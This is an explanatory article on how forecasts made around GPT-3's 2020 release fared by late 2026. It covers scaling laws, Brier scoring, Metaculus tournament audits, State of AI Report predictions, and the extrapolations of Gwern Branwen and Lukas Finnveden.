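# How well predictions made at GPT-3's release about its successors held up

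## GPT-3, its successors, and how an old forecast is scored

The American company OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text. It was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for. Over the next year and a half, forecasting sites, researchers, bloggers and officials predicted what later models would do, when machines would match people at all kinds of tasks, and what would happen to jobs and public safety. Events up to December 2026 have settled most of those predictions. Judging them fairly requires scoring rules and an understanding of the forecasters' starting point in 2020.

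### The model of May 2020

Given some text, GPT-3 assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To write a paragraph, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the total was about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3 × 10²³ operations (FLOP).

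GPT-3 drew attention for how it took on new tasks. Earlier systems needed fine-tuning, in which engineers collected thousands of labelled examples for each task and adjusted the parameters to fit them. A GPT-3 user could instead type some worked examples into the prompt (usually between 10 and 100), add an unfinished one, and let the model continue the pattern, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning, and left open whether the model learns a task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training.

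GPT-3's results were very uneven. It got every two-digit addition problem right, 80% of three-digit ones, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. It correctly answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test from memory, better than models fine-tuned for that test. On analogy questions that used to be part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, it scored 65%, while the average applicant had scored 57%. Brown and colleagues also asked around 80 Americans to distinguish short news articles written by GPT-3 from ones written by journalists. The participants were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while a similar group judging articles from a deliberately bad model was right 86% of the time.

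The same model did badly on other tasks. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, which is about chance. It could almost never unscramble a word spelled backwards. On English exams for high school pupils it got 47%, against 90% for the best fine-tuned system. It had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and over longer passages it repeated and contradicted itself. Sceptics and enthusiasts both quoted the 2020 paper accurately to support their views.

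Brown and colleagues also made a forecast of their own, which people seldom quote. They thought pure next-word prediction would probably run into limits and would need help from another method. They suggested learning goals from people, using reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adding images, and later developers adopted all three.

### What the scaling laws predicted

OpenAI had grounds for building something so large. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had reported on models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. For each they measured the loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. Lower is better. The loss fell along a power law as models, data and training compute grew. For compute C, spent as efficiently as possible,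 the fitted formula is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050, with C₀ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days.

Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. For that much compute, the formula gives a loss of about 1.76, which means the model assigns the right next token a probability of e^−1.76, or 17%, on a geometric average. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, and raises that probability to about 21%. A separate law for model size has an exponent of 0.076, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%.

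These gains are small for the compute they require, but they kept coming. Brown and colleagues extended the compute curve by two orders of magnitude and saw little or no departure from it. Many observers had expected worse. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, whose *The Scaling Hypothesis* became one of the best-known reactions to GPT-3, admitted having thought that the curves had started to bend. Branwen estimated the training cost at about $5 million, which is high for a machine learning project but which a government could easily afford.

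A smooth loss curve is of limited use for predicting what a model will be able to do. The second-largest model in the GPT-3 family, with 13 billion parameters, solved fewer than one in ten three-digit additions, while the largest solved four in five. The loss formula doesn't predict that jump. Part of the jump comes from how answers are scored. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) cites work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that such leaps in arithmetic vanish when wrong tokens are counted instead of wrong answers. Steady improvement on individual digits can produce a sudden rise in fully correct answers. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 63% of the time gets the whole answer right about 10% of the time; at 95% per digit, it gets the whole answer right about 77% of the time.

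Kaplan and colleagues' curves held up better than the advice they drew from them. They recommended using ten times as much compute to train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the development of models as large as GPT-3 to that recommendation. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later tested the recommendation by training more than 400 models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the team's paper, concluded that data should grow as fast as model size, so each should roughly triple when compute grows tenfold. The team's demonstration model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and beat GPT-3 on a large range of tests.

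Kaplan and colleagues also calculated where their own scaling law had to fail. Their recipe increased training data so slowly that, at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, the formula predicted a lower loss than that much data could support. They said the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Training GPT-3 had already used more than a third of that compute. But the contradiction depended on the slow growth of data, so once DeepMind had corrected the recipe, there was little reason to expect a limit at that point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local fit that holds over a large but finite range, with slopes that differ between experimental settings. Extending the 2020 curves therefore meant assuming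 that the setting would stay the same.

### The successors

Five-digit addition was hard for GPT-3 when it was released in May 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on an improved GPT-3, in November 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023. It released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before answering, in September 2024, and GPT-5 in August 2025. By then Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models were competing at the same level. In the autumn of 2026, new leading models appeared almost every month. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that the company believes the model likely marks the onset of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the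 model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and that it operates ordinary software to fill in tax forms or update customer records. On 28 October Google announced what Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, calls its strongest model. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before its release, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a formal one in 30 hours. OpenAI's current frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

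### Marking a probability

Someone who gives an event a 70% chance is not wrong when it fails to happen, so scoring a forecaster requires many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. The example below uses an invented forecaster from May 2020 and three questions that closed at the end of 2022.

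| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model smaller than GPT-3 beats it on a wide range of tests | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| OpenAI lets the public download GPT-3's parameters | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.54 / 3 = 0.18, slightly better than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Nine tenths of the 0.54 came from one confident answer that GPT-4 would be released by the deadline, which it missed by ten weeks. Had the forecaster given that question 50%, the average would have been 0.10. Even so, hedging every answer is not a way to game the score, because on average forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

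Whether a Brier score of 0.18 is good depends on the questions. Metaculus, a site that pools the forecasts of thousands of volunteers, examined its record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and found that its crowd forecast scored 0.207. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by always answering 50%. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster, one whose 70% claims come true 70% of the time, can score close to that when the outcomes are uncertain. Their expected score on a question with a real chance p is p × (1 − p), which is 0.21 at 70% and worse at anything nearer to 50%. In a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the score still exceeded 0.207 by chance nearly a quarter of the time. A Brier score depends on both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the questions, so two forecasters' scores are comparable only on the same set.

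Many forecasts from 2020 and 2021 are of a quantity instead, such as a test score, a sum of money or a year. The careful ones come with a credible interval, a range in which the forecaster expects the answer to fall with, say, 80% probability. About eight of ten such intervals should contain the truth. If only three do, the forecaster was overconfident, since a calibrated one would do that badly less than once in a thousand tries (assuming the questions are independent, which is a large assumption). Counting alone would reward absurdly wide ranges, so Metaculus also uses a measure that takes width into account. For every possible threshold, it computes a Brier score for the probability the forecaster gave to the answer falling below that threshold, then averages the scores. By that measure, the site's crowd did better on quantities than on yes-or-no questions. It scored 0.096 on quantities,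 while spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172.

Converting errors to yearly growth rates makes it possible to compare short and long forecasts of exponential growth. Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to rise tenfold in three years and it rises a hundredfold. The forecast is too low by a factor of ten, and it put yearly growth at 2.2 times when the truth was 4.6 times. Missing by the same factor of ten over a decade would mean an error of only 26% in the yearly growth factor, which is a much better forecast. Growth rates can also mislead when the base period is short. The largest language models went from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020, more than fortyfold a year, and three more years at that pace would have produced a model with over ten quadrillion. Percentage scores can't exceed 100, so it helps to compare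 error rates instead. If a forecast is 90% and the result is 99%, the forecast is off by nine points, but the model makes a tenth of the mistakes the forecaster expected.

Forecasts for dates that have not yet arrived can be only partly tested. If a forecaster in 2020 gave a milestone a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2040, and 2026 ends without it, the first forecast earns an excellent Brier score of 0.01. The second can't be scored yet, but the years without the milestone still provide some information. They rule out the first 10% of the probability, and the midpoint of what remains is at 55% on the original scale, so the forecaster's median should move a little past 2040. This is a weak test for distant dates, so one also has to look at intermediate steps the forecaster described, or at how the same people have since revised their forecasts. Revisions show only how opinion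 has changed, and the new opinion may also be wrong. Early dates are also easier to test than late ones, since a forecast of 2025 can already have failed, while one of 2060 can so far fail only if the milestone arrives early.

### Making a loose claim checkable

Few predictions about GPT-3's successors came with a probability and a closing date. A typical one was that a language model "will never understand" what it writes. This claim can be proved false but can't be confirmed, because "never" sets no closing date, and it doesn't specify a test for "understand". To score it, a grader has to decide which systems count, which test to use, under what conditions, what score is required and by when. One possible version is that no general-purpose language model will score above 75% by the end of 2025 at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, with no help beyond examples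 in its prompt. GPT-3 scored at chance on that test, so the claim is substantive, and anyone with access to the models can check it.

But the checkable version is no longer the sceptic's claim, because the grader added the date and the 75%. The sceptic may have meant an inner grasp of meaning that no score would establish, not even 100%. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raise a related difficulty: psychologists know a good deal about how human abilities develop and what tests of them measure, and nobody has comparable knowledge of machines. A model may pass a test of word meaning using a method that fails on tasks slightly different from those in the test. So when the checkable version turns out to be false, that counts against the original claim only as far as the sceptic would have agreed beforehand that it should, and usually nobody asked them.

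Optimistic predictions should be judged by the same standard. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, mentions several participants who expected the trend to continue in much larger models, with ever more advanced learning from a few examples. They were right, but they named no task, size or year, so it is hard to imagine models improving without the prediction coming true. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin make a useful distinction here. The prediction that the loss will keep following a power law can fail because the curve may flatten, but the prediction that larger models will show new and unforeseeable abilities can't fail unless the forecaster lists some of those abilities in advance. Listing them would also undercut the claim that they are unforeseeable.

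### How a track record misleads

People remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong and forget the rest. If a thousand bloggers each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, one of them will probably get all ten right, and people will still be sharing that blogger's posts six years later. The same selection happens within a single text. Readers remember Branwen's essay for taking scaling seriously early on, but Branwen also wrote in it that GPT-3 was unlikely to lead many organisations to change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. In the small table above, leaving out the GPT-4 question changes a score of 0.18 to 0.025. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.237 in an analysis of a small subset of the site's AI questions and 0.207 in the site's own count of all 64, and the first figure led to the charge that the crowd was near chance. Evaluators can guard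 against this selection by collecting everything a forecaster said on the subject before checking how any of it turned out.

Graders can also go wrong by deciding what a prediction meant after they know what happened. Branwen guessed from the graphs that many benchmarks like WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, "would fall" by the time models had ten trillion parameters. GPT-3 scored 78% on it, the best fine-tuned system 85% and people 94%. A sympathetic grader could say the benchmark fell once any method reached 85%. A strict grader would require 94% from a model given only examples in the prompt. If a model did that with a fraction of the ten trillion parameters, the strict grader would have to decide how to score a guess that was too cautious about ability and plainly wrong about size. It helps to write down the interpretation before grading, and to report the result under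 both interpretations when they differ. The grader's interests matter too. Metaculus graded itself, and a reader of its analysis, while alleging no mistake, asked for the data because of the obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI has a similar conflict in judging that AGI has probably begun, because it sells the model.

The last difficulty is that forecasts about a single technology succeed and fail together. Somebody who believed in 2020 that larger models would keep improving could have made fifty predictions, on translation, programming, exams and so on, and seen most of them come true for that one reason. By a statistical rule of thumb, n questions whose outcomes correlate with one another at a level r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With fifty questions and a modest r of 0.3, that comes to just over three. The simulation by which Metaculus defended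 its 0.207 treated all 64 questions as independent, so luck could probably have affected the result more than the simulation showed. This weakens both the case for the crowd's skill and the case against it. Likewise, a forecaster who got fifty questions wrong by assuming that progress would stall made only one mistake. Questions on which two lines of reasoning gave conflicting answers are more informative, for instance where one forecaster extended a curve and another argued from what GPT-3 could not do.

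## 2021: short-range questions on forecasting sites

The first large batch of forecasts to come due after GPT-3's release came from Forecasting AI Progress, a Metaculus tournament that opened in December 2020. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had commissioned the forecasts in 2019, and another forecasting site, Hypermind, ran the same questions in parallel. The tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 with a clear outcome by June 2023. For all 69, forecasters had to predict a number for a given date. Of these questions, 32 concerned the best score on a benchmark, 17 the number of new research papers on a topic, 10 computing power or its price, and 10 the economy.

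Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists $50,000 in prizes, of which $6,500 was for essays and the rest for accuracy over three rounds. To qualify in a round, forecasters had to answer every question in it, so they couldn't pick only the easy ones. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion*, outcomes later than about mid-February 2022 didn't count towards a forecaster's overall performance. The rounds closed between February and April 2021, so the prize money mostly rewarded accuracy over a year or less.

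Each forecaster drew a probability curve over the possible answers, and the site combined the curves in two ways. One was a time-weighted median. The other gave more weight to forecasters with good records, then made the result more extreme to correct for known human biases.

### Two questions from wording to result

In *What will the state-of-the-art performance on SuperGLUE be on 2021-06-14?* (2020), Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that includes the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 scored at chance. When researchers introduced SuperGLUE in 2019, the best model trailed people by nearly 20 points, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. Between 14 December 2020 and 13 February 2021, 71 people answered the question. Their median was 90.46, and the middle half of their probability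 lay between 90.3 and 90.79. The record on 14 June was 90.4.

This question was easier than it looks, because models from Microsoft and Google had passed the human score by early January, while it was still open. Forecasters could look up the record and only had to judge whether anyone would beat it in the next few months. An earlier Metaculus question, *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline* (2020), was a better test of foresight. The median prediction from 37 forecasters was 11 March 2021, and a model reached the baseline on 30 December 2020, only ten weeks sooner.

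Another question, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, was about the most compute anyone would have used to train a model by 14 January 2022. GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The crowd's median was 16,980, with the middle half between 7,718 and 37,330. The result was about 13,500, so the median was a quarter too high. It implied that the record would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year from GPT-3's release, and the actual factor was about 2.2.

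The recorded overshoot was larger for the same question on 14 February 2023, when the weighted forecast had a median of about 57,000 and the result was 31,700. That result came from a tally of publicly known models, so it could not have included GPT-4, which OpenAI released one month later and had almost certainly finished most of the training for by then. Metaculus gives 321,000 for a later date in the series, ten times the February 2023 result. The crowd may well have underestimated what laboratories were really doing, even though its forecast was higher than the recorded result.

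### Misses on both sides

The earliest audit appeared in July 2021. A forecaster reviewed 259 AI questions from across the site, 64 of which had resolved in a usable form. The audit used the crowd forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer could become obvious.

Sixteen of the 64 questions asked for a number bearing on how fast or how safely AI was developing. Eight of the answers fell on the faster or less safe side of the crowd's median and eight on the other, so the crowd showed no lean in either direction. But only two fell within the middle half of the crowd's probability distribution, compared with the eight or so expected from a calibrated crowd. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 tries. Both answers that fell within the range were counts of research papers, which are fairly easy to extrapolate.

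Another 41 were yes-or-no questions on whether some development would happen by a deadline, usually within a few months. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If those probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been only 2.5%. The crowd seems to have expected too much, but the true chance is higher than 2.5% because developments in AI tend to speed up or stall together.

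The last seven questions were about when something would happen, and six resolved earlier than the crowd's median. They are poor evidence because they leave out milestones that are running late, whose questions haven't resolved yet. The auditor therefore also looked at date questions that were still open. The crowd had given five milestones at least a 75% chance of arriving by then, and two had arrived. Prieto describes the audit's overall result as weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected AI to progress faster than it did.

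### The dispute over "near chance"

In March 2023 another analyst published the Brier score of 0.237 behind the claim that the crowd was near chance, and Metaculus replied with its score of 0.207 for 64 yes-or-no questions. The scores differed because the analyst had used one of the site's AI categories, with about half as many yes-or-no questions, while Metaculus had pooled four categories. Both averaged the score over the whole time each question was open, which is harsher than scoring only the final forecast, made when the answer is often obvious. Across all subjects on the site, averaging over time gives a score of about 0.126, compared with about 0.092 for the final forecast.

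The charge also applied only to the plain median. The analyst acknowledged that the weighted forecast scored 0.182 on Metaculus' 64 questions and 0.168 on the analyst's own smaller set.

Neither side emphasized how easy it is to beat 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Most questions that ask whether something will happen by a given date resolve as no. In the July 2021 audit, the crowd scored 0.203 on the 41 yes-or-no questions. Someone who answered 35% to all of them without reading any would also have scored 0.203. Nobody could have known the best constant answer in advance, but anyone could have leaned toward no on questions with deadlines.

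The dispute showed that the crowd beat a coin flip on yes-or-no questions, but didn't settle whether it beat a simple rule of thumb. The evidence for the crowd's skill is stronger on numerical questions. When Metaculus repeatedly resampled its 88 numerical AI questions, the crowd did as badly as an evenly spread forecast in fewer than 0.1% of the samples. Metaculus also conceded that a good record over such a mixed set, which included questions on AI laws, company funding and export bans, doesn't guarantee that any particular forecast is right.

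### Direction or overconfidence

Prieto's audit, from July 2023, is the most useful of the three for distinguishing directional bias from overconfidence, because it covers one fixed set of questions and sorts them by kind. It uses the weighted forecast when each question closed. Prieto found no overall bias across the 69 questions, but the crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated it on compute and paper counts, and perhaps slightly on the economy. The table groups the same results by whether they fell above, inside or below the middle 50% of the crowd's probability distribution, with "above" always meaning more progress.

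| Kind of question | Number | Above | Inside | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Research papers | 17 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Computing power and price | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Economy | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 69 | 15 | 31 | 23 |

A calibrated crowd would have had about 34 results inside, so 31 is not a worrying shortfall. The overconfidence is in the benchmark row. A typical case is COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. Shortly before the question closed in early 2021, the crowd put half its probability on a June score between 57.32 and 57.61, in effect predicting no change. About a month later a new paper beat the record, and the question resolved at 58.7. The gain was roughly what the trend over several years would have suggested. Because a record can't go down, people who are too sure that it will stand can only err by guessing too low, and overconfidence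 was largely why the forecasts on these questions were too low.

In the other rows the crowd's ranges were wide enough, but all the results outside them fell on the same side. Forecasters had assumed that the number of papers would keep growing exponentially. They expected about 9,600 papers on language processing in the year to January 2022, and researchers posted about 8,100. The worst miss was on graphics chips, where the crowd expected performance per dollar in January 2022 to be three times what it was. A shortage and a boom in cryptocurrency mining had pushed prices up, so this miss is only weak evidence about AI. Prieto also doubts the relevance of several other measures, because most of the top supercomputers run scientific simulations and paper counts over a few months depend on conference deadlines.

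The results are even less informative about GPT-3's successors. The 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 tests or indices, most of them at two or three dates. Nineteen questions were about images, and ten of those came out above the middle half and one below. Eleven were about text, and they showed no clear direction, with five above, two inside and four below. Two of the text questions for February 2023 allowed only models trained without extra data, which excluded any model built like GPT-3.

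Metaculus did have a question about GPT-4 itself, *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021). The crowd's median was 21 August 2022, nearly seven months too early. Metaculus marked the outcome as ambiguous on 1 January 2023, ten weeks before the release, so the error didn't count in anyone's score.

Prieto also concluded that the crowd "narrowly beats chance", because about 70% of its forecasts gave the true answer more probability than an evenly spread forecast would have. A Metaculus researcher objected, in a comment on Prieto's post, that even perfect forecasts often fail this test. Two dice have eleven possible totals, so an evenly spread forecast gives each about 9%. The correct forecast gives less than that to 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12, which together come up in a third of throws, so it would "beat chance" only 67% of the time. The researcher added that many of these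 questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site, and that this made it unfair to compare the results with the site's average on other subjects.

Accuracy didn't vary with the number of forecasters (between about 25 and 100 per question). Prieto found no strong evidence that it was worse at two years than at a few months, but the analysis could have failed to detect even a steep decline. The 95% interval for the effect of a longer horizon runs from −0.002 to +0.002 points of score per day, or about 0.7 points per year in either direction, and the average score was only 0.7.

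Metaculus's weighted forecast did better than the plain median on yes-or-no questions about AI but slightly worse on numerical ones, scoring 0.103 against 0.096 (lower is better). In the discussion of the site's review, Metaculus explained that the crowd had already been overconfident on the numerical AI questions where it did worst, and that making the crowd's forecasts more extreme had added to the problem.

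### One-year predictions without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It graded the eight predictions in its 2020 edition as five hits, one partial hit and two misses, and the eight in its 2021 edition as four hits and four misses. Some of the hits were very good predictions. The 2020 edition predicted that attention-based neural networks like GPT-3 would move from text to images and achieve the best results there. They did so within the year, while forecasters on Metaculus were underestimating scores on ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition. The 2020 edition also predicted a DeepMind breakthrough in structural biology, which came with AlphaFold 2.

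Other hits depend on lenient grading. The 2020 edition predicted "the first 10 trillion parameter model", more than fifty times the size of GPT-3. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts this as a hit because Microsoft demonstrated the training of models with up to 32 trillion parameters. Showing that a system can handle a model of that size is a much smaller achievement than training one to a useful standard. The 2021 edition predicted that a small image model would match the best ImageNet score with a tenth of the parameters. The model that earned the hit had about a fifth of the parameters and made 15% more mistakes. Another hit required AI agents to surpass people in rich game environments, but the stated reason for awarding it is that two systems "make progress in this direction". Judged by the wording of its predictions, the 2021 edition had at most two hits in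 these eight, not four.

The misses include a forecast that ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, would be worth $500 billion. It was worth about $165 billion in October 2022. Another forecast was that Anthropic, then a new company, would publish work on the level of GPT or AlphaGo and become a third centre of AGI research beside OpenAI and DeepMind. It had not done so by the autumn of 2022, but within three more years its models were competing with those of both companies. State of AI Report (2026) says its misses since 2018 were about "Timing, more than direction". The Anthropic case supports this, but the claim is hard to refute because a prediction with no time limit can always come true later.

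Overconfidence is impossible to judge here because the predictions came without probabilities. The nearest substitute is Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), where 31 forecasters gave a median estimate of four, an average of 50% per prediction. The report's own scoring counted five as true. Its writers were well calibrated if they also thought each prediction about as likely as not, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure of each.

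## 2022: curves extended from GPT-3's own results

Most of the forecasts for 2021 looked only a year or two ahead, and few of the forecasters explained why a score should rise. Two writers in 2020 looked further ahead and reasoned from GPT-3's own results. Gwern Branwen argued from the model's falling prediction error that larger networks would become more generally capable. Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, drew curves through GPT-3's test scores and used them to estimate what better scores would cost. The first serious test of both forecasts came in April 2022, when Google announced PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3.

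### From falling error to general ability

Branwen's argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* starts with a program that predicts text one character at a time. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning that *e* is more common than *z* lowers this to about 5 bits, learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together lowers it below 3. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and further gains are tiny. Readers would notice if a program picked the pronoun after "Janelle" at random, but a program that always chooses "she" improves on it by less than 0.02 bits per character.

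People need about 0.7 bits. Branwen offered most of these figures only as illustrations, but the argument depends on little more than their order. Once a model has mastered spelling and grammar, its remaining errors concern causes, motives and physical facts. A model that predicted text as well as people do would therefore have to understand roughly what people understand.

Branwen had long found this argument logical but unconvincing. It shows that a good enough predictor would be intelligent, but not that anyone could afford to build one. Training might require more text than exists, or networks might go on memorising facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because its loss fell about as far as the scaling laws had predicted and it learned new tasks from examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

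The essay's account of that progress mixes two units of loss. Branwen gave GPT-2's loss as 3.3 and GPT-3's as 1.73, and concluded that the loss had halved. But the first figure is in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, and the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In the formula's units, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the loss fell by only a quarter. Branwen then calculated that a thousand times more compute would lower the loss to 1.24, and asked what another 30% reduction could bring when 50% had already brought so much. In consistent units, the next percentage reduction would be slightly larger than the last, so the mistake made Branwen's case look weaker than it was.

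### Branwen's predictions about technology and about institutions

Branwen answered "I don't know" to the question of what a larger model would learn, and added in December 2020 that almost no researcher would go on record with specific abilities either. That leaves few technical predictions to score. The main one was that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful, at a cost of $10 million to $100 million each. Developers did keep scaling up and the models kept improving, though much of the growth was in training data instead of parameters. Another guess was that benchmarks like WinoGrande would be solved by the time models reached ten trillion parameters. The size part of that guess is hard to check because the leading companies stopped publishing parameter counts.

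Branwen also estimated when a model might predict text as well as a person, while calling the extrapolation irresponsible. If GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human, closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute. The largest training runs would reach that amount in 2027 if their compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. If progress came only from falling costs, the price of such a run would drop to about $1 billion in 2038. Branwen presented the 2027 date mainly as a reason to expect the doubling to stop. Training compute did stop growing that fast. Doubling every 3.4 months means growth of more than 11 times a year, but the publicly known record for training compute grew 2.2 times a year up to the start of 2022.

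The essay's predictions about institutions were much less accurate. It described a broad change of course among AI labs as unlikely, let alone an arms race. It described Google Brain, then one of Google's two AI laboratories, as too practical to try, and predicted that DeepMind, the other, would spend another decade or two rebuilding the brain module by module. Rivals had the money and hardware to copy OpenAI, according to the essay, but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

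For a few months this looked right. By late October 2020, nobody had published a comparable model with even a tenth of GPT-3's parameters. But by May 2022, when Branwen wrote a sequel, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and both of Google's laboratories were prioritising scale. In October 2025, Branwen added a note to the original essay answering its question about an arms race: "Roughly, yes." If "unlikely" meant a 20% chance, the forecast's Brier score is 0.64, which is poor.

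The essay contains a good argument against its own forecast. It quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it. GPT-3 had just shown other laboratories that such a model could be built. Branwen treated conviction as a fixed trait of each laboratory, but a laboratory could gain it from seeing a rival succeed.

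The sequel made a similar error. It predicted that for the next two years large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. The companies would instead use the models internally, for tasks such as ranking search results, and startups would produce the striking applications. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later. Branwen has since called this the sequel's "most important wrong prediction", and says that the launch panicked the large companies into dropping their restrictions and led Google to merge its two laboratories.

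Branwen also says that nobody could have foreseen such a moment. That is a fair defence of the timing, because OpenAI itself hadn't expected ChatGPT to be so popular, but it's weaker as a defence of the forecast. The forecast went wrong because the large companies followed once someone else had gone first, as they had after GPT-3. The half of the forecast about startups was more accurate, since OpenAI was much more like a startup than like Google.

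The sequel's technical predictions did better, though not all have been confirmed. Branwen predicted that neural networks would take over the analysis of tables of data, where older methods had long dominated, and judged this largely true in later notes. Branwen also expected scale to stop tiny, deliberate distortions from fooling image models, but listed this in the notes as still unproven. A forecast about a successor to Gato, DeepMind's single model for games, robots and text, went untested because Google redirected DeepMind towards building a competitor to ChatGPT.

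### Finnveden's curves

Branwen had judged the benchmark trends by eye, but Finnveden calculated them from the results of the eight models of different sizes that Brown and colleagues had trained and tested for the GPT-3 paper. The tests fell into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic.

Finnveden first rescaled all the scores so that 0 was the score expected from random guessing and 1 was the best achievable score. Where a human score existed, Finnveden assumed a maximum about five points above it. Finnveden described the maximum for translation as a fairly arbitrary guess.

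Finnveden then plotted these scores against each model's loss instead of its size. All eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which was far more than the small ones could use efficiently. This made the small models look too good for their size, so a trend based on size would have understated the benefit of making models larger. OpenAI's average over all the tests rose sharply at the end of the curve, largely because arithmetic had ten tests while the average category had four or five. When Finnveden gave every category equal weight, most of the acceleration disappeared.

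Finnveden then fitted S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach the maximum. Locating the midpoint of such a curve reliably requires data from beyond it, and there was little of that in 2020, so Finnveden fixed the midpoint at half the maximum. Finally, Finnveden converted loss into compute using Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws, and compute into dollars.

WinoGrande, the pronoun test, shows how this works. Random guessing gets 50% and people get 94%, so the assumed maximum is 99%. GPT-3's 78% becomes (78 − 50) / (99 − 50) = 0.57. Suppose, for round numbers, that the model of GPT-2's size got 60%, which becomes 0.20. Its loss was 2.2, and GPT-3's was about 1.8. On this S-curve, each equal percentage fall in loss multiplies the odds (the score divided by its distance from 1) by the same factor. Here an 18% fall in loss raised the odds from 0.26 to 1.33,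 a factor of 5.2. The human score of 94% becomes 0.90, or odds of 9, and reaching it requires a further fall of about 21%, to a loss of 1.43.

The price follows from two exponents. In the law that Finnveden used, loss falls with the 0.076th power of model size and compute rises with its 1.74th power, so

compute needed ∝ (1 / loss)^(1.74 / 0.076) ≈ (1 / loss)^23.

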